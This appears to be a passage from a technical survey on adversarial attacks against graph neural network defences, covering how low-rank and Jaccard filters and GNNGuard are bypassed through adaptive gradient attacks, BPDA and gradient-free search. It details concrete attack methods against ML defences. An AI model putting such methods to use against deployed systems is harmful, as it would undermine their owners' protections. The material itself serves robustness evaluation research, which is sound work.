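Only targets with a high degree should then be at risk. They fitted a power law to the degrees in each graph to estimate the probability that a node has a degree of at least σ₁₀², which was 0.0013 for Citeseer, 0.0019 for Cora ML and 0.0037 for Polblogs. They concluded that a rank-10 approximation leaves out the attack with very high probability.

Their own results do not fit well with the claim that the attack almost always vanishes. If it did, the filtered network should have been about as accurate under Nettack as on the clean graph, but on Citeseer its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Changes to the papers' words, which the argument does not cover, may explain part of the loss.

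The deeper problem is that the argument compares only the sizes of the patterns. The filter decomposes the sum A + δA, so a small change can merge with a strong pattern already in A.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the star with four leaves, the other two papers have no links. An attacker adds one link, so √n = 1, and σ₂ = 2. A rank-2 filter removes the link if it joins the two unlinked papers but not if it joins the hub to one of them, although the argument predicts that the filter will remove it wherever the attacker puts it. Linking the hub to an unlinked paper turns the graph into a star with five leaves. Its only non-zero singular values are two copies of √5, or about 2.24, so truncation at rank 2 leaves the new link untouched. Both changes have the same size, but only the link to the hub lines up with the directions that the filter keeps.

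### LowBlow

Entezari and colleagues tried to break their own filter with an attack they called LowBlow. It computes the SVD of δA, the matrix of changes that Nettack makes to the graph. It then replaces some of the largest singular values of δA, and their singular vectors, with the corresponding ones from the clean graph, and adds the result to A. It treats the feature matrix in the same way. This is meant to put the changes into the largest singular components, which the filter keeps.

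LowBlow cut the filtered network's accuracy to 0.31 on Citeseer, compared with 0.64 under Nettack. Accuracy fell to 0.35 on Cora ML and 0.38 on Polblogs. Without the filter, the GCN scored between 0.05 and 0.06 on all three graphs, so the filter still helped, but far less than it did against Nettack.

Nobody could carry out LowBlow on a citation graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that it produces a dense matrix with continuous values, whereas a citation either exists or does not. It also ignores any limit on the number of changed edges, and it copies patterns from the clean graph into the attack instead of searching for the most damaging change within the strong patterns. Its partial success therefore shows that the strong patterns can be attacked, but gives little idea of how much damage a proper search could do.

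### Can a defender notice such an attack?

Entezari and colleagues themselves responded to LowBlow by arguing that an attack on the strong patterns is noticeable because it changes the degree distribution, the number of nodes with each number of links. In their plots, the attack affected only nodes with very high degrees. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the degrees before and after the attack came from the same power law.

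They then restricted the attack to edge changes that preserve the degree distribution. This changed mainly the singular values of the weak patterns, as with Nettack. They concluded that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank and that their filter therefore stops them. They supported this with a plot of the singular values, but did not report the filter's accuracy against the restricted attack.

A defender who relied on this test to detect tampering would get many false alarms. Entezari and colleagues set it so strictly that, by their description, it rejects 95% of pairs of samples that come from the same distribution.

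The test is also hard to use in practice, because it compares the attacked graph with the clean one, and a defender facing a poisoning attack has only the attacked graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues make the same point about the spectrum (the full list of singular values). They consider it unclear how a defender could exploit an unusual spectrum without knowing the clean graph or what spectra to expect. A defender with a trusted earlier copy of the graph could make the comparison, but could then also inspect the new links directly.

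Even an enforceable rule about degrees might not help much. Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on Citeseer with and without a limit on changes to the degree distribution, and the limit did not significantly reduce the damage to a GCN. They concluded that attackers should always respect the limit, since it makes them harder to detect and barely weakens the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues, who left the limit out, add that the degree distribution is only one arbitrary property of a graph and has no clear relationship to the classes of individual nodes.

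However, the Citeseer experiment used an undefended network. A limit on degrees could matter more for an attack on the low-rank filter, because the most effective such attack adds links to nodes that already have many.

### An attack that uses the directions the filter keeps

Mujkanovic and colleagues built an attack that changes whole edges within a budget. Ordinary Nettack uses much of its budget on links that the filter removes, and the derivatives of the SVD are too unstable to guide a gradient attack's search. Their attack therefore replaces the filter, during the search only, with a simple estimate of how much of each new link would survive.

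The estimate treats the attacked graph as the clean matrix A plus a change δA. Because A is symmetric, each pattern is built from a single list of numbers v, apart from a possible minus sign. The r lists that the filter keeps span an r-dimensional space, and truncation projects every row of A onto that space.

Row i of the matrix can be read as the position of node i, with one coordinate for every node in the graph. Adding a link between i and j moves node i by one step along axis j, and moves node j by one step along axis i. The score of node j measures how much of a step along its axis survives the projection:

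P_jj = v₁(j)² + v₂(j)² + … + v_r(j)²,

where v₁(j) is the j-th number in the first list. A score of 1 means that the whole step survives, and a score of 0 means that none of it does. Since a link involves two steps, its weight is the average of the two scores:

W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj) / 2.

The attack then approximates the filtered graph as

filter(A + δA) ≈ filter(A) + δA ∘ W,

where ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. The term filter(A) is constant, and the rest has stable derivatives.

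On the star with four leaves, a rank-2 filter keeps two lists. Both give the hub the number 1/√2. One gives every leaf 1/√8 and the other gives every leaf −1/√8. The scores are therefore

hub: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

leaf: 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4

and a paper without links scores 0. The table compares the estimated weight of each possible new link with the weight it has if the SVD is recomputed after the change.

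| New link | Estimated weight | Weight after recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| Hub to unlinked paper | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leaf to leaf | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Leaf to unlinked paper | 0.125 | 0.36 |
| Unlinked paper to unlinked paper | 0 | 0 |

The estimates are too low here, but they rank the links correctly, which is what the attacker needs to choose between them. They assume that the kept directions stay roughly the same after the attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that this holds in practice, and suggest that changes along the dominant directions should even strengthen them. This happens in the star, where a fifth leaf strengthens the existing pattern, so the whole link survives.

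Links to high-degree nodes survive for the same reason. A star with d arms has a largest singular value of √d, so a node with many neighbours tends to create a strong pattern of its own. The filter has to keep this pattern to preserve the genuine graph, and a false link to the node looks like another arm of the star.

The scores of all nodes add up to r, so at rank 50 on a graph of 2,485 papers, the average score is only about 0.02, and most randomly chosen links would almost disappear. But the strongest patterns usually have only a few large entries, so the scores are concentrated in a few nodes. Entezari and colleagues estimated that only about three to five nodes in each of their graphs had a degree of at least σ₁₀². They treated these nodes as rare targets that the filter might fail to protect. An attacker can also use them as endpoints for false links to other nodes.

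Mujkanovic and colleagues added the weights to several attacks. The gradient attacks used the approximation directly. Nettack added log W_ij to its score for each link, which heavily penalises links that the filter would erase. The brute-force attack ignored links with a weight below 0.2 and tried the rest in descending order of weight. After each search, they tested the chosen changes against the real filter. The first working version took about three days, compared with half an hour for the Jaccard filter.

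### The collapse on Cora ML

With a global budget of 2% of the edges, or about 101 changes, the attack reduced the filtered network's accuracy on Cora ML to below 24%. Mujkanovic and colleagues left the filter out of their main graph of results because it did so much worse than an undefended GCN that including it would have made the other defences impossible to compare. They also report results for poisoning with a budget of 2.5% and evasion with a budget of 5%, where the filtered network's accuracy was 24% in one case and 9% in the other. Guessing at random among the seven topics would give about 14%.

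Even the single-step gradient attack, which flips all its edges at once and was weak against the other six defences, worked well against this filter. The filter scored less than 0.02 under evasion on the study's summary measure of robustness, where a network that ignores links scores zero.

Unlike the changes in attacks on a plain GCN, these joined nodes with very high degrees and central positions in the graph, and more of them joined papers on the same topic. Mujkanovic and colleagues take the increase in same-topic links as a sign that the filter does remove some links between topics. The filter therefore forces the attacker to use other links, but these are worse for the defender.

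High-degree nodes are normally hard to attack. In the poisoning tests of Ngo and colleagues on undefended networks, which allowed the same small number of changes for every node, attacks caused only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes to be misclassified. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such advantage when they let the number of changes grow with the node's degree. A few false links normally have little effect on a hub because it has many genuine ones, but they can do great damage once the filter has made the hub's pattern dominant in the graph.

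Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a variant of the original 2020 defence, using rank 50 rather than rank 10 and filtering only the adjacency matrix, not the features. The original might therefore have done somewhat better or worse. However, a lower rank still keeps the strongest patterns, which are the ones the attack uses. Filtering the features is also unlikely to have made the defence succeed, because in preliminary tests against changes to features, they found no considerable gain over a plain GCN, even when the attack ignored the filter.

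The attack had no limit on degree changes, so it did not test Entezari and colleagues' reply to LowBlow. Someone who knew what the degrees should be might notice about a hundred new links to the largest hubs. But the filter does not check for such changes, so a defender would need a second defence to catch them.

### Which patterns do attacks change?

The low-rank filter is based on the observation that attacks change the weak patterns and leave the strong ones alone. Mujkanovic and colleagues checked this by comparing singular values before and after global attacks with a budget of 7.5%. Attacks designed for the filter changed the strong patterns more, and the weak ones less, than attacks on a plain GCN did, as expected, since the attacker had a reason to avoid the weak patterns.

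More surprisingly, some effective attacks on the plain GCN also changed the strong, low-frequency patterns, even though nothing in that network discouraged changes to the weak ones. The original observation was therefore specific to Nettack, and suppressing the weak patterns would not be a complete defence even against an attacker who did not know about the filter.

A theoretical analysis had already raised doubts. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, call the justification for the low-rank filter inaccurate. They studied the normalised adjacency matrix, which a GCN uses to mix features, and its eigenvalues, which play the same role as singular values but can be negative. Eigenvalues near 1 belong to low-frequency patterns and eigenvalues near −1 to high-frequency ones. When an attacker adds a link between nodes i and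 j, their formula for the change in an eigenvalue λ is

Δλ = 2ab − λ(a² + b²),

where a and b are the entries for i and j in the corresponding eigenvector.

Suppose λ = 0.9, a low-frequency pattern. If a and b are both 0.1, the eigenvalue changes by only 0.002. If a is 0.2 and b is 0, it changes by −0.036, eighteen times as much. The eigenvalue of a low-frequency pattern therefore changes little when the new link joins two nodes that play a similar part in the pattern, but much more when it joins a node central to the pattern to one outside it. For a high-frequency pattern with λ = −0.9 and both entries equal to 0.1, the eigenvalue changes by 0.038.

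Chang and colleagues prove that low-frequency patterns are more stable than high-frequency ones only when their eigenvalues fall within a range that depends on which link the attacker changes. Their proofs assume eigenvectors without negative entries. This cannot hold for every eigenvector of a connected graph, because the leading one is positive everywhere and all the others are at right angles to it. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how the simple rule can fail than for identifying which patterns are safe, and it is weaker evidence than the adaptive attack.

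### Low-rank defences after the adaptive attack

Researchers continued to use the idea that attacks mainly affect the weak patterns after the original filter failed. ProGNN, which also favours low rank, appeared in the same year as the filter. Deng and colleagues use the 50 strongest patterns to build a new, sparse graph, arguing that attacks barely affect them. Alchihabi and colleagues start with a truncated SVD and adjust its vectors while training the network. They keep the largest singular values fixed because, they write, inconspicuous attacks do not alter them.

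Their method did much better than the original filter against Metattack, with an accuracy of 77.7% on Cora when the attack had changed 20% of the edges. But Metattack is not designed to pick edges that survive truncation, so this result does not show whether the method fixes the weakness that Mujkanovic and colleagues found. The large benchmark of Ngo and colleagues does not test this either, because it excludes attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism.

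*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-rank idea to a model's internal features rather than to the graph. It trains a generator that adds artificial labelled nodes and links to an attacked graph. Training penalises all but the strongest patterns in the generator's internal features. In the paper's measurements, the strongest patterns contained more information about the classes than about the attack.

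Wang and colleagues' method adds artificial links to the graph but does not remove the attacker's. On Citeseer, it added 785 links, which lowered the attacker's share of the edges from 25% to about 20.6% simply by enlarging the graph. The authors prove a bound on the error of a simple linear classifier trained on the internal features, but state that the bound does not guarantee the robustness of the GNN the defender finally uses.

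## Non-differentiable steps and what they do to an attack

The term "non-differentiable" covers four different situations. In one, an ordinary gradient attack works unchanged, and in the other three, the attacker has to repair the gradient or search without it. Researchers sometimes describe both the Jaccard filter and the low-rank filter as non-differentiable and conclude that gradient attacks cannot get through them, but that conclusion does not follow from the term alone.

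### What a gradient gives the attacker

The gradient of the attacker's loss gives, for every pair of nodes, the rate at which the loss would rise if the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix increased slightly. One backward pass through the model computes this rate for all pairs, whereas testing every flip separately on the smaller Cora ML graph would take about three million runs of the model.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient attacks with a random search that was allowed to run the model the same number of times. On graphs of Reddit discussions, the random search never worked well, while the gradient attacks brought the accuracy of most models close to zero at the largest budgets.

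When a filter g stands in front of the classifier, the classifier receives G = g(A, X), and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂A_ij = Σ_kl ( ∂L/∂G_kl ) · ( ∂G_kl/∂A_ij ).

The attack's gradient is the product of ∂L/∂G, from the classifier, and ∂G/∂A, from the filter. If ∂G/∂A is zero or badly wrong, the attack stalls, even if the filtered model is easy to fool.

Apparent robustness of this kind is called gradient masking. It gives weak protection, because the damaging graphs still exist and the attacker may find them another way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These defences were meant to protect image classifiers against small, deliberate changes to a picture. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and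 one partly.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of the problem. A one-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or an attack without access to the model may beat one with full access. Random sampling may find successful changes that the gradient attack misses. The attack may also succeed no more often with a much larger budget.

### A mask that depends only on features

The Jaccard filter multiplies each entry of the adjacency matrix by a mask:

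G_ij = M_ij · A_ij,

where M_ij is 1 if the two papers' Jaccard score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The score depends only on the papers' words. For an attacker who changes only links, M is therefore a constant, and

∂G_ij/∂A_ij = M_ij, so ∂L/∂A_ij = M_ij · ∂L/∂G_ij.

In the earlier example, the filter would delete a link from u to w, because they share no words, and keep a link from u to x, because they share one. Suppose ∂L/∂G is 0.5 for the link to w and 0.3 for the link to x. The attacker then gets gradients of 0 and 0.3. The zero is correct, since adding a link that the filter deletes changes nothing. The gradient steers the attack towards x, which is why Mujkanovic and colleagues could use their gradient attacks on this filter unchanged.

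Replacing the mask with something smoother would weaken this attack, because the attack would use part of its budget on links that the filter deletes. The attacker only has to make sure that the code computes the mask for all pairs of papers, since most of the links the attacker might add do not exist yet.

If the attacker can also edit the words, the Jaccard score changes during the attack, and the mask is no longer constant.

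### A threshold on something the attacker changes

A hard threshold is a step function:

h(z) = 1 if z ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold function's derivative with respect to z is 0 everywhere except at z = c, where it is undefined. The zero derivative is misleading if the attacker can change z, because a tiny change usually has no effect but a larger one may cross the threshold.

Athalye and colleagues handled non-differentiable steps with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the prediction, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. For a filter whose output resembles its input, the simplest approximation is the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

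Suppose a filter g rounds the brightness x of one pixel to the nearest tenth, and the classifier is right as long as

f(g(x)) = 0.2 − g(x)²

is positive. The pixel starts at 0.42, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.05. The filter rounds 0.42 to 0.4, so f is 0.04 and the classifier is right. The true derivative is

f′(0.4) · g′(0.42) = −0.8 · 0 = 0,

which gives the attacker no direction. With the identity as a stand-in, the estimate is −0.8 · 1 = −0.8, so the attacker should increase x. A step of 0.025 times the gradient's size raises x to 0.44. The filter still returns 0.4, the estimate is the same, and the next step raises x to 0.46. Now the filter returns 0.5, f is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong.

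An attack can fail if it replaces the real filter on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. An attacker who used the identity on both would accept x = 0.449, because 0.2 − 0.449² is slightly negative. But the real filter rounds 0.449 back to 0.4, which the classifier gets right. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective against one image defence and many times less effective against another.

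Rounding of this kind is a real defence, known as bit-depth reduction. Guo and colleagues had tested it in 2018 alongside four other ways of transforming a picture before classification:

| Transformation | Obstacle for the attacker | Method used to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Not differentiable | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Not differentiable | BPDA with the identity |
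| Cropping and rescaling | Random | Averaging over random draws |
| Dropping random pixels and filling them in smoothly | Both | BPDA and averaging |
| Quilting (rebuilding the picture from patches of clean ones) | Both | BPDA and averaging |

Guo and colleagues had reported that the strongest of these defences kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0% with the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Their attack could also make the classifier choose any wrong label the attacker wanted. The low-rank graph filter was modelled on JPEG compression, which had already failed as a defence for images.

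Another defence in the same study, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the model. But an attack transferred from another model was more effective, reducing accuracy to 67%, which is a symptom of gradient masking. BPDA, using a ramp in place of each jump from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 30%.

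### GNNGuard and its cut-off

GNNGuard contains a threshold that the attacker can move. Zhang and Zitnik (2020) designed it as an addition to an existing GNN. At each layer, it compares linked nodes by cosine similarity, rescales the similarities around each node, gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes and deletes the most suspicious links. A memory term mixes the new weights with those from the previous layer so that the graph does not change too abruptly between layers.

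The paper describes a learned rule for deleting links, but the original code switches that rule off. The version that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked deletes every link with a similarity below 0.1.

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard only against Nettack and Metattack, neither of which accounts for the defence. Under Nettack on Cora, a GCN classified 25% of the target papers correctly without a defence, 52.5% with the Jaccard filter and 70.5% with GNNGuard. On part of the arXiv graph, the GCN scored 42.5% with the full GNNGuard, 40.5% without its memory and 35% without its deletion step.

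If C_ij is the similarity between nodes i and j, the weight before rescaling is

S_ij = A_ij · C_ij · 1[C_ij ≥ 0.1],

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the first layer, C depends only on the original features, so the cut-off is a fixed mask like the Jaccard filter's. From the second layer on, C depends on representations that the network has already mixed across links, and the attacker can change it by changing the graph.

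The derivative with respect to any entry A_kl is then

∂S_ij/∂A_kl = 1[C_ij ≥ 0.1] · ( C_ij · ∂A_ij/∂A_kl + A_ij · ∂C_ij/∂A_kl ),

because the cut-off's own derivative is zero almost everywhere. A link with a similarity of 0.09 contributes nothing to the gradient, even if one more false link nearby would lift it to 0.11 and make it count. Similarly, the gradient gives no warning that a genuine link at 0.11 is about to disappear.

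The position of the cut-off in the formula matters as well. A simplified comparison uses two versions of the weight:

cut-off on the product: A_ij · C_ij · 1[A_ij · C_ij ≥ 0.1]

cut-off on the similarity: A_ij · C_ij · 1[C_ij ≥ 0.1]

The two formulas give identical results on any graph whose entries are zeros and ones, but their gradients can differ. For example, two unlinked nodes might have a fixed similarity of 0.4, which is above the cut-off. Because A_ij is 0, the product is also 0, so a cut-off on the product blocks the gradient and the derivative with respect to A_ij is 0. With the cut-off on the similarity, the derivative is 0.4, so only the second formula lets the attacker see which new links would be useful.

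Mujkanovic and colleagues placed the cut-off differently from GNNGuard's published code so that it would not suppress the gradient with respect to the links. They also recommend switching off threshold filters while searching for an attack, so that every possible link has a gradient, and then testing the attack on the intact defence. GNNGuard was not one of the two defences that kept some advantage over a plain GCN in their comparison.

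### A derivative that exists but is unstable

Some steps have a derivative at almost every point, but its values are too large or erratic to be useful. GNNGuard's rescaling step can cause this problem. It divides each weight by the sum s_i of the weights around the node:

Γ_ij = S_ij / s_i, so ∂Γ_ij/∂S_ij = (s_i − S_ij) / s_i².

A gradient attack works with fractional links during its search, so a node may temporarily have only very weak links. If it has two, each with a weight of 0.00001, the derivative is 25,000. GNNGuard skips the division if the sum of the weights is below a limit, normally 0.000001. Mujkanovic and colleagues raised this limit to 0.01 during their attack, which reduces the derivative in the example to 1.

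The low-rank filter has a more serious form of the problem. For a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors v, a small change δA moves the i-th eigenvector by about

δv_i ≈ Σ_{j≠i} [ (v_jᵀ δA v_i) / (λ_i − λ_j) ] · v_j.

Suppose v_jᵀ δA v_i is 0.01. If the two eigenvalues are 3 and 2, v_i moves by 0.01 in the direction of v_j. If they are 3 and 2.99, the formula gives a movement of 1, which is the length of the eigenvector. If they are equal, the choice of eigenvectors is arbitrary and the derivative is not well defined.

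Some of this instability cancels when the filter puts its patterns back together. In exact arithmetic, the only gaps that matter are those between a kept eigenvalue λ_i and a discarded one λ_j. The filter multiplies the part of δA that connects their two directions by

λ_i / (λ_i − λ_j),

which is 3 for eigenvalues of 3 and 2, and 300 for 3 and 2.99. But software that differentiates the eigenvectors one by one also divides by the small gaps between pairs of kept eigenvalues, and rounding errors can prevent the large terms from cancelling. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided the calculation by estimating how much of each new link would survive.

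Foth and colleagues faced the same difficulty with graph transformers, models that can compare every node with every other and often use eigenvectors to describe each node's position. Their smooth stand-in had to match the real model on every actual graph, change continuously between graphs and take little computation. For eigenvectors, they used the approximation above, calculated from the clean graph.

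The estimate for the low-rank filter fails the first of these requirements. In the star example, it gave a link to the hub a weight of 0.5, when the true weight was 1. It also replaced the filter on both the forward and backward passes, which had worked badly for images. The attack still succeeded, probably because the estimate ranked the possible links well.

An attack that relies on an approximation can also fail. On the Reddit graphs, Foth and colleagues found that their adaptive attack on SAN, a transformer that uses eigenvectors, did less damage than an attack transferred from a GCN. They suggest that the approximation may have added noise to the gradient or made the search harder. An attack can therefore be adapted to a defence and still make that defence look much more robust than it is.

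### Randomness

A defence may also make random choices, such as resizing a picture by a random amount. The gradient then depends on the draw, and a change that works for one draw may fail for the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by averaging, a method known as expectation over transformation. If t is a random transformation, then

∇ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ_m ∇ f(t_m(x)),

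where t₁ to t_k are k random draws. The noise in the average falls with the square root of k, so ten draws reduce it to about a third.

One defence randomly switches off parts of the network. An attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Another defence resizes each picture at random and adds a random border. Its accuracy was 32.8% under the strongest attack its designers tried, and they dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over random draws reduced its accuracy to 0% as well.

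GRAND, one of the graph defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues studied, blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes during training. A poisoning attack simulates this training at every step, and the search was very noisy when the random choices changed each time. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore used the same random seed throughout the attack, so that the choices stayed the same.

An attack built with a fixed random seed may work only against a model trained with that seed, as happened with some of the altered graphs used against ProGNN. The attackers solved this by training several models with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack, a form of averaging that takes little compute.

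### Searching without gradients

An attacker can avoid using derivatives by changing the graph, running the real defence and observing the result. This works even when the defence has hard thresholds or unstable derivatives, though a random defence may need several runs for each change. The greedy brute-force attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues does this for a single target. It repeatedly makes the most damaging flip around the target and its neighbours until the prediction is wrong or the budget runs out.

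The number of model runs grows in proportion to Δ · n · d, where Δ is the budget, n the number of nodes in the graph and d the target's degree. For a paper with four neighbours in the smaller Cora ML graph, one round covers

5 · 2,484 − 10 = 12,410

possible flips. The subtraction removes the ten pairs within the group of five, which the first term counts twice. Four rounds take about 50,000 runs. This is practical for a small model, and in the local tests, projected gradient descent and Nettack rarely beat it.

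The same method is far too slow for a global attack. Each round would have to try 3,086,370 pairs, so a budget of 253 flips, or 5% of the edges, would take about 781 million runs. Poisoning would be even slower, because each run would include training a new model. For local poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore reused the changes found by evasion attacks.

Greedy search and gradients also evaluate only one flip at a time. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that two flips can each reduce the attacker's loss separately but increase it together. Even for a single flip, the loss may move in the opposite direction from what the gradient indicates, because a link jumps from 0 to 1 instead of changing slightly.

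Their evasion attack is a genetic algorithm that starts with a population of random lists of flips and scores each list by the model's remaining accuracy. It then combines parts of the best lists, makes random changes and repeats. Most random changes would be useless on a large graph, so the algorithm favours links to target nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

On average, the genetic algorithm reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack, PRBCD, a version of projected gradient descent that saves memory by working on a random block of possible links at a time. In attacks on single nodes of Cora ML with up to ten link flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and the genetic algorithm on two. PRBCD was better when only one flip was allowed.

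Much of the gain came from the choice of objective. Accuracy is a step function, so gradient attacks have to replace it with a smooth loss, but a genetic algorithm can use it directly. In a basic version of the search on Cora ML, this change alone reduced the model's accuracy from 78.86% to 54.02% at a budget of 5%. For a single target, however, accuracy is either 0 or 1 and is the same for a near miss as for any other failure, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues went back to a smooth loss.

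The attack needs only the model's outputs, so an attacker could apply it to a filter without computing derivatives. But it needs a great many outputs, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic in some settings. An attacker with a private copy of the defence can run it as often as time allows, but one who has to query someone else's system may be noticed or blocked.

### Do discrete filters prevent gradient attacks?

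Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, compare their trained purifier, GPR-GAE, with the Jaccard filter, the low-rank filter and GOOD-AT, which uses trained detectors to find suspicious links. They write that the three older methods rely on discrete, non-differentiable steps that prevent direct gradient-based adaptive attacks, so they tested those methods only with attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. However, Mujkanovic and colleagues had already attacked the Jaccard filter with ordinary gradients.

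Which statement holds depends on the kind of step:

| Kind of step | Example | Does an ordinary gradient attack work? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask fixed by the features | Jaccard filter | Yes | None needed |
| Threshold on something the attacker changes | GNNGuard after its first layer | Only in part | Move, smooth or switch off the threshold during the search |
| Unstable derivative | Low-rank filter | Poorly | Use a stable estimate |
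| Randomness | GRAND during training | Poorly | Average over draws or fix the seed |

The claim is wrong for the Jaccard filter. A direct gradient attack does work poorly against the low-rank filter, but the cause is instability, and a stable estimate makes an adaptive gradient attack possible. The claim fits GOOD-AT best. That method deletes every link that a detector flags, and its detectors use the outputs of a GCN, which can change when the attacker changes the graph. Even there, the obstacle is a threshold, which an attacker could try to replace with a smooth approximation.

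Lee and Park note that each of these filters needs its own attack strategy, and that filters with hand-written rules are highly vulnerable to carefully crafted attacks. But their transfer tests probably make the older filters look stronger than they are. On Citeseer, with a budget of 25%, the low-rank filter kept an accuracy of 59.8%, compared with 40.0% for a plain GCN. The adaptive attack on Cora ML did far more damage to the same type of filter with a budget of only 2%, though the graph and training set-up were different.

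## How an adaptive evaluation is run, and what the main one found

A filter's success against an attack means little if the attacker had no chance to take the filter into account. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has fully specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker may know and change. If the defender then changes the defence, an adaptive attack has to account for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on its test data.

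### Which attacks count as adaptive

A transfer attack is not adaptive, because the attacker built it against a different model. This is true even if the attack does a lot of damage or the other model was also a defence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is adaptive if the attacker runs it on the defended model, since the gradients then depend on the defence. It may still be weak if the attacker has not adjusted it to handle problems such as the low-rank filter's unstable gradients. The name of an attack does not show whether it was adaptive. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that papers on graph defences often mention "PGD" without further explanation. They conclude that the authors almost always attacked an undefended GCN and then tested their defence on the altered graph.

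Greedy brute-force search requires no insight into the defence, but it is adaptive because it tries every flip on the defended model itself.

A defence's own designers can also run adaptive attacks. The designers of Soft-Median-GDC, a network that reduces the influence of unusual neighbours, ran adaptive gradient attacks directly on it, but Mujkanovic and colleagues later found stronger ones. Entezari and colleagues attacked their own low-rank filter with LowBlow, which is harder to classify because it uses knowledge of the filter but falls outside the usual threat model.

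### What an attack can prove

A model's robustness at budget Δ is its accuracy on the worst graph that the attacker could make:

R(Δ) = the minimum of acc(Ã) over all graphs Ã within the budget.

Nobody can check every graph, so an attack finds one bad graph, and the accuracy on that graph is an upper bound on R(Δ). If a paper claims that a defence keeps 75% accuracy when an attacker changes 5% of the edges, an attack that reduces accuracy to 60% refutes the claim. An attack that reduces it only to 78% doesn't confirm the claim, because R(Δ) could still be 40%. A certificate gives a lower bound on R(Δ).

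An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, and when two models are compared, one bound may be tighter than the other. Many researchers have worked on attacks designed for the GCN, while the attacks on a particular defence may be new. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore think their estimate for the GCN is closer to the truth than their estimates for the defences. A defence that looks slightly more robust than a GCN may have faced a weaker attack, but that is less likely to explain why a defence looks less robust.

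Running several attacks tightens the bound. If one attack fools a classifier on half the test inputs and another fools it on the other half, each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who picks the better one for each input reduces it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting this combined figure.

### Earlier lessons from image classifiers

The case for adaptive testing comes from research on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting pictures that an attacker had altered. Many missed altered pictures even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. With full knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten by choosing a suitable loss function for each. The detectors relied on the assumption that altered pictures differ intrinsically from natural ones, but the attacks showed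 that an attacker could avoid these differences. Edge filters rely on a similar assumption about false and genuine links.

Adaptive tests then became common for image defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen. Most of the defences were no more robust than a baseline model.

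A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. But no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

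### Forty-nine graph defences and a sample of seven

Graph researchers had largely ignored these lessons when Mujkanovic and colleagues began their study. They collected 49 defences from major conferences and journals and sorted them by approach. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, usually the most cited in each category, and preferred those with public code. They included two fixed filters, Jaccard and low-rank, because both were popular and they worked on different principles.

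| Approach | Defence | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | Jaccard-GCN | Deletes links between papers with few shared words |
| Clean the graph before training | SVD-GCN | Keeps the strongest patterns of links |
| Adjust the graph during training | ProGNN | Alternates between changing the graph and the network |
| Change the training | GRAND | Blanks out the features of random nodes |
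| Weight links by a rule | GNNGuard | Reduces or removes links between dissimilar nodes |
| Weight features by uncertainty | RGCN | Represents nodes by probability distributions and trusts uncertain features less |
| Combine neighbours more robustly | Soft-Median-GDC | Gives less weight to neighbours far from the median |

The last approach limits the effect of outliers. If five neighbours of equal weight have the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9, their mean is 2.6 but their median is 1. A soft median moves the result towards the median while keeping the calculation differentiable.

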